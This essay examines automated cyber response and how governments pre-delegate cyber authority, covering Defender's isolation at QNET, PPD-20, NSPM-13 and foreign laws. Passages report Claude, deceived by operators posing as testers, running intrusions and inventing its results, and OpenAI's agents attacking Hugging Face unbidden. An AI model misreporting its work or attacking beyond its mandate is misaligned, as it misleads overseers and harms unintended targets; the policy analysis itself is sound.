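# Automated Cyber Response and the Delegation of Authority to Machines

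## What is an automated cyber response, and why authorise one in advance?

An automated cyber response is a defensive or offensive action that software takes against suspected malicious activity without a person approving that particular action. It can range from disconnecting one laptop from a company's network to causing a cyber effect on somebody else's equipment. A cyber effect is the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, networks, data or the things they control. People still authorise the response in a loose sense, by installing the software, setting its limits and switching it on. Pre-delegation means granting authority before an event so that a subordinate or a machine may act without asking again. Companies and governments both do this, mainly to save time.

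### One intrusion, by hand and by software

An intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company, illustrates how much time is at stake. Microsoft, whose Defender product protected the company's machines, has published a timeline precise to the second. A user opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows utility that attackers often abuse. The utility then fetched more code from a server the attacker controlled. That code ran at 09:23:20, and two detection engines flagged it within the same second.

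If a person has to approve the next step, the alert joins a queue at the security operations centre, the team that watches the company's network. Once the alerts ahead of it are cleared, an analyst opens it, checks whether the odd command came from an intruder or from a colleague doing maintenance, perhaps rings the laptop's owner, and decides to isolate the machine. Clicking the button takes a moment and the isolation a few seconds more, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting and checking. At night or on a weekend, the wait in the queue can account for most of it.

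At QNET, no person triggered the isolation. Defender spent 102 seconds correlating the alerts and selected isolation at 09:25:02. The isolation routine, which Microsoft describes as the one an analyst would trigger by hand, started 14 seconds later and finished 12 seconds after that. The whole sequence took 128 seconds, four-fifths of it spent on the decision. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on the laptop. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no time for a manual response, so the time QNET saved is unknown. Microsoft also puts the precision of such verdicts at 99 per cent, which means that about one isolation in a hundred would affect an uncompromised machine.

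The ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), better shows the hours that people can lose. On 31 March 2021, The Irish Times reported, the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware gangs favour on the first infected workstation. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the tools but did not block them. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) gives a timeline of what followed. On 12 May a hospital passed alerts of malicious activity to the HSE's technology office. On 13 May the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. At 01:00 on 14 May the attackers set off the ransomware, and at 02:50 hospitals began to report encrypted systems. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems, and 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning.

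Human slowness was only part of the problem. On 13 May, the hospital that had raised the alarm and the Department of Health each prevented an attack on their own network, working at human speed. The HSE had no security operations centre or chief information security officer, and its alerts went to people who did not think it was their job to act on them. Still, the delay made the response much less targeted. Isolating one workstation might have been enough in March, but by May the HSE was disconnecting a national health network.

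### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation classify these arrangements by the human's role. A human is in the loop if they must approve each action, like the analyst with the button. A human is on the loop if they can watch and stop actions, like an engineer who sees a pending block and has thirty seconds to cancel it. A human is out of the loop if they have no part in individual actions, as when a mail filter deletes infected attachments.

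The labels describe a system's design, which can differ from what happens in practice. QNET's analysts were on the loop because they could review an isolation and reverse it. But they did nothing during the 128 seconds, and the analyst who picked up the incident found it already contained. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that when a machine finishes an action before its supervisor could have intervened, it has in practice acted without authority. That seems too strong for the isolation of a laptop whose owner chose the setting and can undo the result. It fits an irreversible action better, because the supervisor's only control was the power to stop it.

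### Delegating to people and delegating to machines

Discussions of pre-delegation often fail to distinguish between two grants of authority. A president may let a commander order certain cyber operations without further approval, as US presidents have done by directive. A commander may let a machine carry out certain actions without waiting for an operator. Either can exist without the other. A general with wide standing authority may still approve every operation personally, and QNET's laptop went offline without any government delegating authority.

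A commander with delegated authority can still wait or consult the government if the target seems wrong or recent news may have changed what an attack would mean. An inquiry can later ask the commander to explain the decision. Software acts on conditions that somebody set earlier, and it pauses only where its designers built in a pause. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes this as a shift of authority from approval at the moment of action to design beforehand. If a defence system cuts off part of a power grid and things go wrong, a regulator may find that no person took that action and that responsibility is spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners.

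The amount of authority given to the machine also varies. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish fixed playbooks, in which a person has chosen the response and the software only carries it out, from what they call agentic defence, in which the software uses the context to choose among several permitted responses. They consider fully agentic defence largely conceptual so far and say that most deployed systems operate under tight rules. Defender at QNET falls somewhere between the two, since it selected isolation as the measure most likely to contain the attack, but chose from responses that Microsoft had built for it.

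The two grants can also be combined. A president authorises a class of operations, a commander configures software to act within that class, and a program the president has never heard of then exercises the president's authority. Each step may be sensible on its own, but the president may have pictured an officer using that authority.

### The argument for speed

People who favour delegating to machines generally argue that a correct decision is worthless if it comes too late, not that machines judge better. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a defence system that may have to isolate a smart-grid substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from cascading, while the procedures for approving that step take minutes or longer. They call this a "governance latency gap". Where it exists, requiring a person's approval means accepting that the response will come too late.

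Oktenli makes the military version of the argument. He argues that slowing autonomous systems to human pace gives an advantage to an adversary who does not slow down, so the limits must be built into the machine as enforced conditions on what it may do. He would still require a person's express authorisation for actions that risk irreversible harm. His dispute with more cautious writers is therefore largely over which actions need that authorisation.

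On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made this argument officially in a joint warning about frontier AI models, the most capable available. They expected these models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They added that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that "defenders must do the same."

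The warning is weak evidence because the agencies cited no incident or measurement. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described the text as light on details and mostly a restatement of core advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be there. The agencies acknowledged that their recommended actions were not new. They urged company leaders to use AI to spot problems earlier and respond faster, but did not recommend that software act without approval. A firm could follow their advice with an analyst approving every step.

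### How much faster have attacks become?

Oktenli starts from a case described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They then had it probe roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second, a rate no human team could sustain.

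The attackers, however, still had people choose the targets, approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, a database theft, the figures were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. Even with the shortest machine time and the longest human time, approval took about a seventh of the total in the first sequence. So human approval need not add much time when a machine has already prepared the decision. Attackers can arrange approval more easily, because they choose when to attack and can have someone ready, whereas a defender may have to decide at three on a Sunday morning.

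Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to TechInformed's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people.

By July 2026 that judgement was out of date. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes how AI agents ran an intrusion into its production systems from end to end. The agents took some 17,600 actions, according to Fortune (2026). Most failed, but the agents replaced them so quickly that the failures hardly mattered. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, says that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used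 autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), from the security firm Sysdig, reconstructs an attack of 28 November 2025. The intruder found working credentials in a publicly readable storage folder and took over an administrator's account eight minutes later. Brucato and Clark infer the use of AI from the style and pace of the code and from invented details, such as account numbers made of ascending and descending digits. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (Morris) recounts a criminal campaign, described by Google's threat researchers, in which a coding chatbot did much of the building and the attackers went from one compromised cloud environment to mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

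None of these cases includes a comparison with the same attack by a skilled person without AI, so they show that AI-run attacks can be very fast but not how much of that speed is new. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech (2026), argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* that very little of it is. Hutchins stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware worm that by his account infected millions of systems in 2017, and he points out that self-spreading attacks go back to a student's worm in 1988. He thinks vendors are selling an old problem as a new one, and that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks do not require AI. The Sysdig case partly supports his view, because the intruder began those eight minutes with keys that somebody had left in public.

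Hutchins is persuasive about novelty and prevention, but he does less to weaken the case for automated response itself. If attacks have moved faster than people can respond since 1988, the reason for letting software react first predates current AI models and still applies whenever prevention fails. AI does seem to increase the number of people who can mount a fast, adaptive attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) makes that case in its title, and *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly finds that AI narrows the gap between middling and elite attackers more than it extends what is possible. A larger number of capable attackers would lengthen the queue for the analyst who has to approve each response.

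Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson than the vendors do. It used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it in hours rather than the usual days. It then changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a human responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### When both sides delegate

Isolating one's own laptop gives a foreign government nothing to answer. The danger that concerns strategists begins when automated actions reach into other people's networks, because the owners of those networks may respond, and the exchange may escalate, which is to say grow in intensity or scope. This can come about in several ways:

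- Deliberate escalation is a step up that the actor intends and expects the other side to see as one. A government shuts down part of a rival's power grid to force it to back down.
- Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that the other side takes as crossing a line the actor did not know or intend to cross. An operator blocks suspicious traffic to protect its own grid, and the block disables control systems across the border.
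- Accidental escalation comes from an event that no responsible person ordered, such as a malfunction. A faulty update makes a defence program attack a foreign ministry's servers.

Automation adds a problem of timing to all of these. Each side runs a response loop, a repeated cycle of detecting, deciding and acting, and two loops interact when each side's action is the other side's input. If both governments have delegated the deciding to software, the loops can continue without either leader's involvement. At QNET's pace of 128 seconds per response, the software could reply fourteen times in half an hour. An aide might need that long to establish what had happened and find the minister. By then the exchange may be over, or it may be much larger than anything the minister would have approved. The second outcome is called flash escalation, in which interacting automated systems escalate a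 conflict faster than people can intervene.

No case of this between states is publicly known, and states have so far largely shown restraint in cyber conflict. But the simpler part of the worry, an attack that ends before the people responsible know about it, has already happened. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke in, though nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch that day without realising that it was involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

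## What have governments already authorised in advance?

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but governments normally act under a written authority, usually secret, when they cause cyber effects on other people's networks. The fullest public example is the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, which President Obama issued in October 2012 as Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked it in 2013. President Trump adopted a different policy in 2018, but it is still secret, so PPD-20 remains the best guide to the conditions a US president attaches when letting somebody else decide.

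### What PPD-20 covered

The directive sorts operations by whose computers they affect, whether the owner has agreed and what the operation is for:

- Network defence protects a computer or network from within. The owner does it, or somebody else does it with the owner's consent, and it involves no unauthorised access to anyone's machines.
- Defensive cyber effects operations cause effects outside the US government's networks in order to counter an imminent threat, an ongoing attack or other malicious activity.
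- Nonintrusive defensive countermeasures are the mildest of these defensive operations. They need no unauthorised access and cause only the minimum effect that will mitigate the threat.
- Offensive cyber effects operations are all the others that aim to cause effects outside government networks, apart from espionage.

PPD-20 did not change the existing rules on network defence. A US agency that let software isolate the agency's laptops, as Microsoft's Defender did at QNET, would not have needed permission under the directive. The restrictions applied to effects outside the government's networks, including effects on the networks of American companies.

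Defensive and offensive operations differ in their purpose. Wiping a foreign server is defensive when the server is attacking a US hospital, but the same program wiping the same server is offensive if a commander wants it gone before a war. Software cannot determine the purpose by inspecting the server, so someone has to specify beforehand which situations count as an attack.

### What the president kept

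Under PPD-20 the president had to approve any operation that the responsible department head thought reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". The White House defined these as loss of life, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy, serious economic impact on the United States, or "significant responsive actions against the United States". The rule applied to espionage as well as attacks.

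The clause about responsive actions required a department head to predict how a foreign government would react before acting alone. Inadvertent escalation usually comes from getting such a prediction wrong. The rule also depended on the official's own estimate, so one who sincerely thought retaliation unlikely did not have to ask for approval.

Except in emergencies, the president also had to approve operations likely to cause effects inside the United States. For effects abroad, the government had to obtain the consent of the countries concerned. There were exceptions for military action the president had already approved, for self-defence with notice afterwards, and for cases where the president decided that the need outweighed the risk.

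### Emergency Cyber Actions

PPD-20's plainest example of pre-delegation concerned emergencies. It authorised the Secretary of Defense to carry out a defensive operation without the president's prior approval if there was no time to get it. Other department heads with suitable legal powers could do the same. The threat had to be imminent or the attack already under way, and the operation had to follow procedures that the president had approved. The official then had to determine that:

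1. the action was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage with lasting national impact on essential government functions, critical infrastructure or the mission of US forces;
2. network defence and law enforcement would not be enough or would come too late, and no measure with existing approval suited the case better;
3. the action was "reasonably likely not to result in significant consequences";
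4. it would be nonlethal in purpose, action and consequence;
5. it would go no further in magnitude, scope and duration than the threat required;
6. the department had coordinated with others, such as State, Justice, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, where practicable;
7. it complied with the Constitution, other laws and presidential orders.

A secretary could therefore act without the president only if the threat was grave and the response was mild. A secretary could perhaps disable the server that was directing an attack on an American power grid. Knocking out the attacker's own grid would have needed the president's approval, because it would risk deaths and retaliation.

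The third condition is oddly worded. For routine responses, PPD-20 required a method "not reasonably likely" to have significant consequences, but an emergency action only had to be reasonably likely not to have them. If an official put the chance of serious retaliation at 40 per cent, the routine response would arguably fail, while the emergency action would arguably pass because retaliation was more likely not to happen. The drafters may not have intended any difference.

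An emergency action that would cause effects inside the United States had to meet further conditions, including that no form of military support to civilian authorities could prevent the harm. In every case the department head had to report to the president as soon as feasible.

Even a secretary with a lawyer already on the line would need minutes to make all seven judgements. The emergency power saved the time needed to reach the president, but somebody still had to reach the secretary. The power would therefore have been useless against an attack that finished within seconds.

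### Standing procedures and "levels of delegation"

A less famous passage of PPD-20 comes closer to a standing permission. Departments were to write criteria and procedures for responding to persistent malicious activity and submit them to the president for approval. Once the president had approved them, a department could presumably respond to each new case that met the criteria. Responses had to use the minimum action required and could not be reasonably likely to have significant consequences. They were for cases in which network defence or law enforcement would be insufficient or too late.

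The White House also wanted policy decisions to be broad enough to guide later proposals with the same operational and risk parameters. For example, a decision to permit one way of disabling one kind of criminal server could guide later proposals to use that method on the same kind of server.

Under the directive's annex, the Defense Department had two months to present the first phase of a plan for testing and introducing nonintrusive countermeasures, with a review of their legality and technical feasibility. Several departments and the heads of the intelligence agencies had six months to report on a framework of "options, roles, and levels of delegation" for responding to signs of an imminent threat and to a debilitating attack on the United States or the internet. The resulting plans have not become public. The directive never mentions automated decisions, but if officials considered letting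 software respond to an attack, that framework is a likely place for them to have discussed it.

### NSPM-13 and the departments that lost a say

Trump replaced the earlier policy in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) collects what was publicly known about it. Under the memorandum, the Secretary of Defense can reportedly receive "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive military cyber operations. A member of the Joint Staff, which advises the country's senior military officer, said that whoever received such authority could also make the coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make.

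The older process required consensus among departments, including State and Defense, so a single objector could hold up an operation. Under NSPM-13, according to a Washington Post report that Lin cites, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing. That weakened the department best placed to predict a foreign government's reaction and removed a delay in which someone might have noticed a mistake. Supporters of the change saw that delay as the problem, since a target can disappear while departments argue.

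The Joint Staff member said in 2018 that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level". The public does not know which decisions those are, how NSPM-13 defines a time-sensitive operation, how long a delegation lasts or whether a commander may pass it further down. The word "well-defined" suggests limits on the mission, the target or the effect, but nobody outside the government can check them.

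Members of the House Armed Services Committee also had to ask for the memorandum for more than a year before the White House let them see it in early 2020. By then Congress had passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 15 days of the president delegating authority for military cyber operations.

In 2022 the Biden administration set out to revise the memorandum, and the argument over delegation became public. The revision would reportedly give the State Department more influence over "third-party notifications", meaning whether and how the United States warns a country before passing through its networks to reach an adversary. The chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to advise on cyber strategy, feared that the changes would limit the secretary's freedom of action.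 One of them, Representative Mike Gallagher, warned that involving other departments while an operation was being carried out could undermine national security. The Washington Post then described a smaller change, under which the Pentagon would have to keep the White House and the State Department informed of its reasons for going ahead.

Lin thought the two camps had posed the question badly. Lin argued that a president should decide when an operation could have strategic effects and set off serious escalation, as with nuclear weapons. But an attacker can make a cyber effect almost imperceptible or very large, and most operations fall far below the strategic level. Lin therefore saw little sense in requiring presidential approval for all of them, and thought the government should publish which operations need it. One example would be any operation that could reasonably affect an adversary's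 nuclear command and control.

Lin's example sorts operations by target, while PPD-20 sorted them by likely consequences. Rules about targets are easier to automate, because a program can compare a target with a list of forbidden ones but cannot reliably forecast whether a foreign government will retaliate. Such rules still depend on accurate intelligence, since a network that looks ordinary may also carry traffic for nuclear forces.

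No text of a Biden revision has become public, and neither has any order cancelling NSPM-13. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, still traced the department's posture to authorities it gained in 2018. The delegation therefore seems to survive in some form, though its current terms are unknown.

### What Congress added in 2018

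The authority Sutton described, to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity, also has a basis in statute. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, revised what is now section 394 of title 10 of the US Code. The revised section affirms that the military may, "when appropriately authorized", conduct cyber operations short of hostilities and outside areas of fighting, and it classes clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities.

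That classification matters in practice because US law requires the president to sign a written finding for each covert action, meaning an operation in which the government intends to hide its role. Traditional military activities are exempt. The statute thus removed a legal doubt that might have meant the president had to approve secret military cyber operations one at a time. Congress still asks for written notice of sensitive military cyber operations, but the notice can come up to 48 hours afterwards.

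Section 1642 of the same act covers cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the National Command Authority (the president and the Secretary of Defense) determines that one of these countries is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States, it may authorise Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, to respond. The response must be appropriate and proportional, and it may take place in foreign cyberspace.

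The trigger here is a campaign, which can last for years, rather than a single attack. After one determination about Russia, for example, Cyber Command could respond to many separate intrusions without another determination. This is pre-delegation in the full sense, to a military command whose officers must judge what is proportional each time. The section makes no provision for software to make that judgment.

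### The American texts of 2026

The White House published a new national cyber strategy in March 2026. It pledges to use the government's whole range of offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, disrupt threats before they reach US networks and impose greater consequences on foreign hackers, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) reports that the strategy also promises to adopt AI-powered security products to defend federal networks and "deter intrusions at scale".

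A strategy of this kind states intentions but does not authorise anyone to attack. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* criticises it for containing a lot of "we will" and very little about the steps that would follow, and reports that much of the implementation plan is classified. The strategy's promise about AI concerns the government's own networks, where an agency needs no special authority to let software block an intruder.

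US law generally makes it a crime to break into somebody else's computer, even to stop a thief. In August the administration issued a memorandum that lets vetted US companies conduct operations against foreign cybercriminal groups if the government has approved them in writing beforehand. According to Defense One, the memorandum left open how the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense would divide the work and avoid disrupting one another's operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* that the Justice Department was still working through the rules on 9 September. The FBI, meanwhile, wanted to disrupt criminal groups more often.

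The breadth of each approval affects whether people or software choose the targets. If officials approve a single operation against a named group's servers, people have made the important decision, even if a program carries it out. If they approve a category of operations for several months, a company could set its software to attack each new server that seems to belong to the group, and the software would then choose the targets with the government's permission. Public accounts of the memorandum do not make clear which kind of approval the government intends.

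#### The directive on autonomous weapons

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is the order that comes closest to addressing machine authority. It tells the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and replaces President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. It also gives the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and orders a yearly review of the directive. The update and a classified annex to NSPM-11 were both due by 3 September.

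The current edition of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dated January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Their designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It would normally require the senior review for a drone that picked out and bombed a data centre by itself, but not for a program that picked out and disabled the same data centre.

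Because of the exclusion, Directive 3000.09, the United States' best-known policy on human judgement over weapons, does not apply to automated cyber response. Cyber operators remain subject to other rules, including the law of armed conflict and their own chain of command. Congress's additions do little to address automated cyber response. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, for instance, deals with notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive and with legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

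Some analysts want the update to cover more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, along with the drone that carries out the strike. That argument concerns lethal weapons, but anyone who accepts it would struggle to explain why a program that attacks through a network should escape review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

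The revision was still pending when Tan wrote on 24 July. Three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to have become public. The Pentagon may have missed the date or issued a revision it has not released. Either way, the latest public version is still the 2023 edition, which excludes cyberspace capabilities.

#### The missing Pentagon strategy

The Pentagon's cyber strategy is in a similar state. On 2 September three people familiar with the plan told Defense One they expected its release early the following week, though two warned the date could change. It would be the department's first since 2023. Its expected priorities were to integrate cyber operations into every kind of warfare, gain an advantage over adversaries and reorganise the cyber force. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort.

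Sutton, whose office was writing the strategy, spoke at a conference about cyber operations and AI on 22 September, two weeks after the strategy was expected. Otto's account of the speech mentions no published strategy, and none seems to have appeared since, so it is unknown what the strategy would allow software to do. Breaking Defense (2026) had earlier quoted Sutton as promising a "very clear and specific vision" of how to enable AI for the cyber force. That vision might include agents that act alone, or only tools that help an operator find weaknesses and write code.

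Sutton's speech suggested a motive for automation other than speed. Commanders were asking for far more cyber operations than the force could deliver: "The demand far exceeds the supply we have." If the force is short of trained operators, software that needs less of their attention becomes attractive even for operations that aren't urgent. A wider delegation from the president would do little to relieve that shortage.

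### Japan's independent commission

Japan has put more of its rules into public law. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation on what the government calls active cyber defence. It allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and neutralise a server being used for an attack, even one abroad. The police may act where leaving the server alone would risk serious harm to life, health or property. The Self-Defense Forces need an order from the prime minister, who can give one when the attack is especially sophisticated and organised and appears to come from a foreign actor.

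Either force normally needs approval from a new independent commission before it acts. The prime minister appoints the commission's members with parliament's consent. If the server is abroad, the foreign minister must also be consulted first. The United States moved in the opposite direction with NSPM-13, which removed outside objectors from the process.

The Japanese law has an exception for urgent cases, in which the police or the military can act first and notify the commission afterwards. This resembles PPD-20's emergency power. In any system of prior approval, such an exception could become the normal procedure if most serious attacks unfold within minutes. There is little practice to judge by so far, because the government planned to bring the law into full operation in stages up to 2027.

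The same legislation explicitly assigns a task to a machine, which is rare. The government may collect certain communications data to look for signs of attack, but an automatic process must select the relevant technical data, such as internet addresses, before officials analyse it. Parliament intended this step to protect privacy by keeping officials from reading the content of people's messages. Designated officers still decide whether to enter a server.

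### Britain, Canada and Germany

British ministers can approve operations by category. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the foreign secretary may authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authorisation can cover all acts of a certain description for up to six months. If an operation needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must also approve the minister's decision, but in urgent cases can do so up to three working days later.

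The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, works under a 2019 statute that distinguishes defensive from active cyber operations. The defence minister can authorise activities or classes of activities for up to a year, but must consult the foreign minister about defensive operations and needs the foreign minister's request or consent for active ones. The statute forbids causing death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence. An independent Intelligence Commissioner approves some of the agency's other authorisations, but not those for defensive or active cyber operations.

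Germany has been more restrictive. Its constitution leaves most policing to the states and requires parliament's consent for armed military deployments, so federal agencies long lacked a general power to disable an attacker's server abroad. The federal cyber security office can order large telecommunications companies to redirect harmful traffic or to send clean-up commands to infected devices. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to expand active cyber defence within constitutional limits.

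The British and Canadian authorisations matter most for automation because they can cover a class of acts over months without requiring a person to approve each one. But neither statute was written with autonomous agents in mind, and an agency would still have to show that its software's actions were necessary and proportionate.

### China and Russia

Almost nothing comparable is public for China or Russia. In 2024 China's armed forces set up a separate Cyberspace Force under the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party controls the military. Chinese doctrine strongly emphasises central control, which might suggest a reluctance to delegate. Espionage seems less tightly controlled. Files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, were leaked in 2024, and US prosecutors later alleged that its staff broke into some foreign systems on their own initiative and then tried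 to sell the stolen data to state agencies.

In 2011, Russia's defence ministry published general principles for military activity in "information space", including a right of self-defence. Russia divides its cyber operations among military intelligence and other security services, and does not publish who may approve which operation. It is unknown whether Russia or China has let software strike back, so an American commander cannot assume that an official in either country chose a particular response, or that a machine did.

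### Does any of these texts delegate to a machine?

None of the public texts gives authority to a machine. PPD-20 refers throughout to the heads of departments and agencies. The 2018 statute refers to the president, the secretary and Cyber Command, and the laws of Japan, Britain and Canada refer to ministers, commissioners and officers. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority is exercised, so a program cannot be part of it.

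The same memorandum still gives an individual in the chain wide latitude to use a program. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. This describes a human on the loop, so a system that acted first and let its operator stop it afterwards could meet the definition.

PPD-20's emergency conditions would be harder to automate. Software could enforce a limit on the size or duration of an effect, and could perhaps check whether a block on the government's own network had failed. But the directive made a department head responsible for judging, in the circumstances of the time, whether action was necessary in self-defence and how a foreign government was likely to react. An official who made those judgements months earlier, for every future attack of a certain kind, would be reading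 the directive loosely. The procedures for persistent malicious activity are better suited to automation, because people write the criteria first and apply them to cases later.

The US Army is already planning software that would test these limits. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to possible contractors about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme's AI agents would be "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and to identify and neutralise targets. Neutralising could mean disabling a threat temporarily or completely, or deleting it from the target. The command described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

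David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already attacked targets that nobody intended. The intrusion at Hugging Face supports his point about unintended targets. But the documents describe an early-stage product that the army would like to have, and do not authorise its use. An officer would need separate authority to switch the agents on, most likely under NSPM-13 or its successor.

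If such agents go into service, the orders and rules of engagement for each operation will determine how much the agents may decide alone. Those documents could require an operator to confirm every target, or let the agents attack anything that fits a description until the mission ends. The US military does not normally publish its rules of engagement for cyber operations.

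## What do automated defences do today without waiting for a person?

Companies that sell automated defences publish manuals for them. Microsoft's manual for Defender, the product that isolated the laptop at QNET, covers the process from the first signal to undoing the automated action. Armed forces disclose less about their own systems, though the US Army has recently described what its AI agents may and may not do.

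### From sensor to undo button

Microsoft calls Defender's automatic responses "attack disruption". Microsoft's documentation describes a sequence that most automated defences share in outline:

1. Sensors record activity. Defender takes in data from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications.
2. Software scores the activity. Defender's detectors and machine-learning models connect related events, so a suspicious email and a strange login an hour later can count as one incident.
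3. The score has to pass a threshold, or an AI agent judges whether to act. Defender uses a threshold, and Microsoft says it keeps the precision of containment decisions at 99 per cent or higher.
4. The software picks a response from a permitted list. Microsoft wrote Defender's list, and customers can exempt particular users, devices and internet addresses.
5. The software carries out the response through programs that already control the machine or account.
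6. A person or a timer reverses it. A security team can undo any of Defender's actions. An isolated machine also reconnects by itself after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

The timer stops a mistaken isolation from lasting indefinitely, but it could also reconnect a compromised machine that nobody has cleaned.

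The permitted list limits how much damage a wrong decision can do. Isolation blocks nearly all of a machine's traffic but keeps its link to Microsoft's security services. If an intruder is using a device that Defender does not manage, Defender can have the machines it manages refuse traffic from that device's address. It can also disable a user's account or, more mildly, have protected machines reject the account while it still works elsewhere. All of these actions affect the customer's own machines and accounts. Trial versions extend them to the customer's accounts with two outside services, Okta and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

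Customers set an automation level for each group of devices. Microsoft's configuration guide explains that attack disruption acts without approval even at the "semi" level, whose name suggests that a person would approve each response. To prevent action without approval, the customer must choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises for only a few devices. A company may therefore have delegated more to the software than its managers realise.

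### Why the threshold has to be so high

Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's sensors record a million harmless events a day and ten malicious ones. A detector that catches all ten, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, raises 1,010 alarms, of which only about 1 per cent are real. Analysts can sort through these alarms, but software that disconnected a machine after every alarm could wrongly disconnect a thousand machines a day.

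Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. To reach 99 per cent in this example, the detector could raise only one false alarm every ten days, or one for every ten million harmless events.

Combining signals reduces false alarms. Suppose the software acts only when two unrelated detectors flag the same event, and each wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events. Both will wrongly flag the same event about once in a million, or once a day in this example. If they still catch every attack, precision rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. The real gain is smaller because detectors are seldom unrelated. An administrator doing unusual maintenance may set off several at once.

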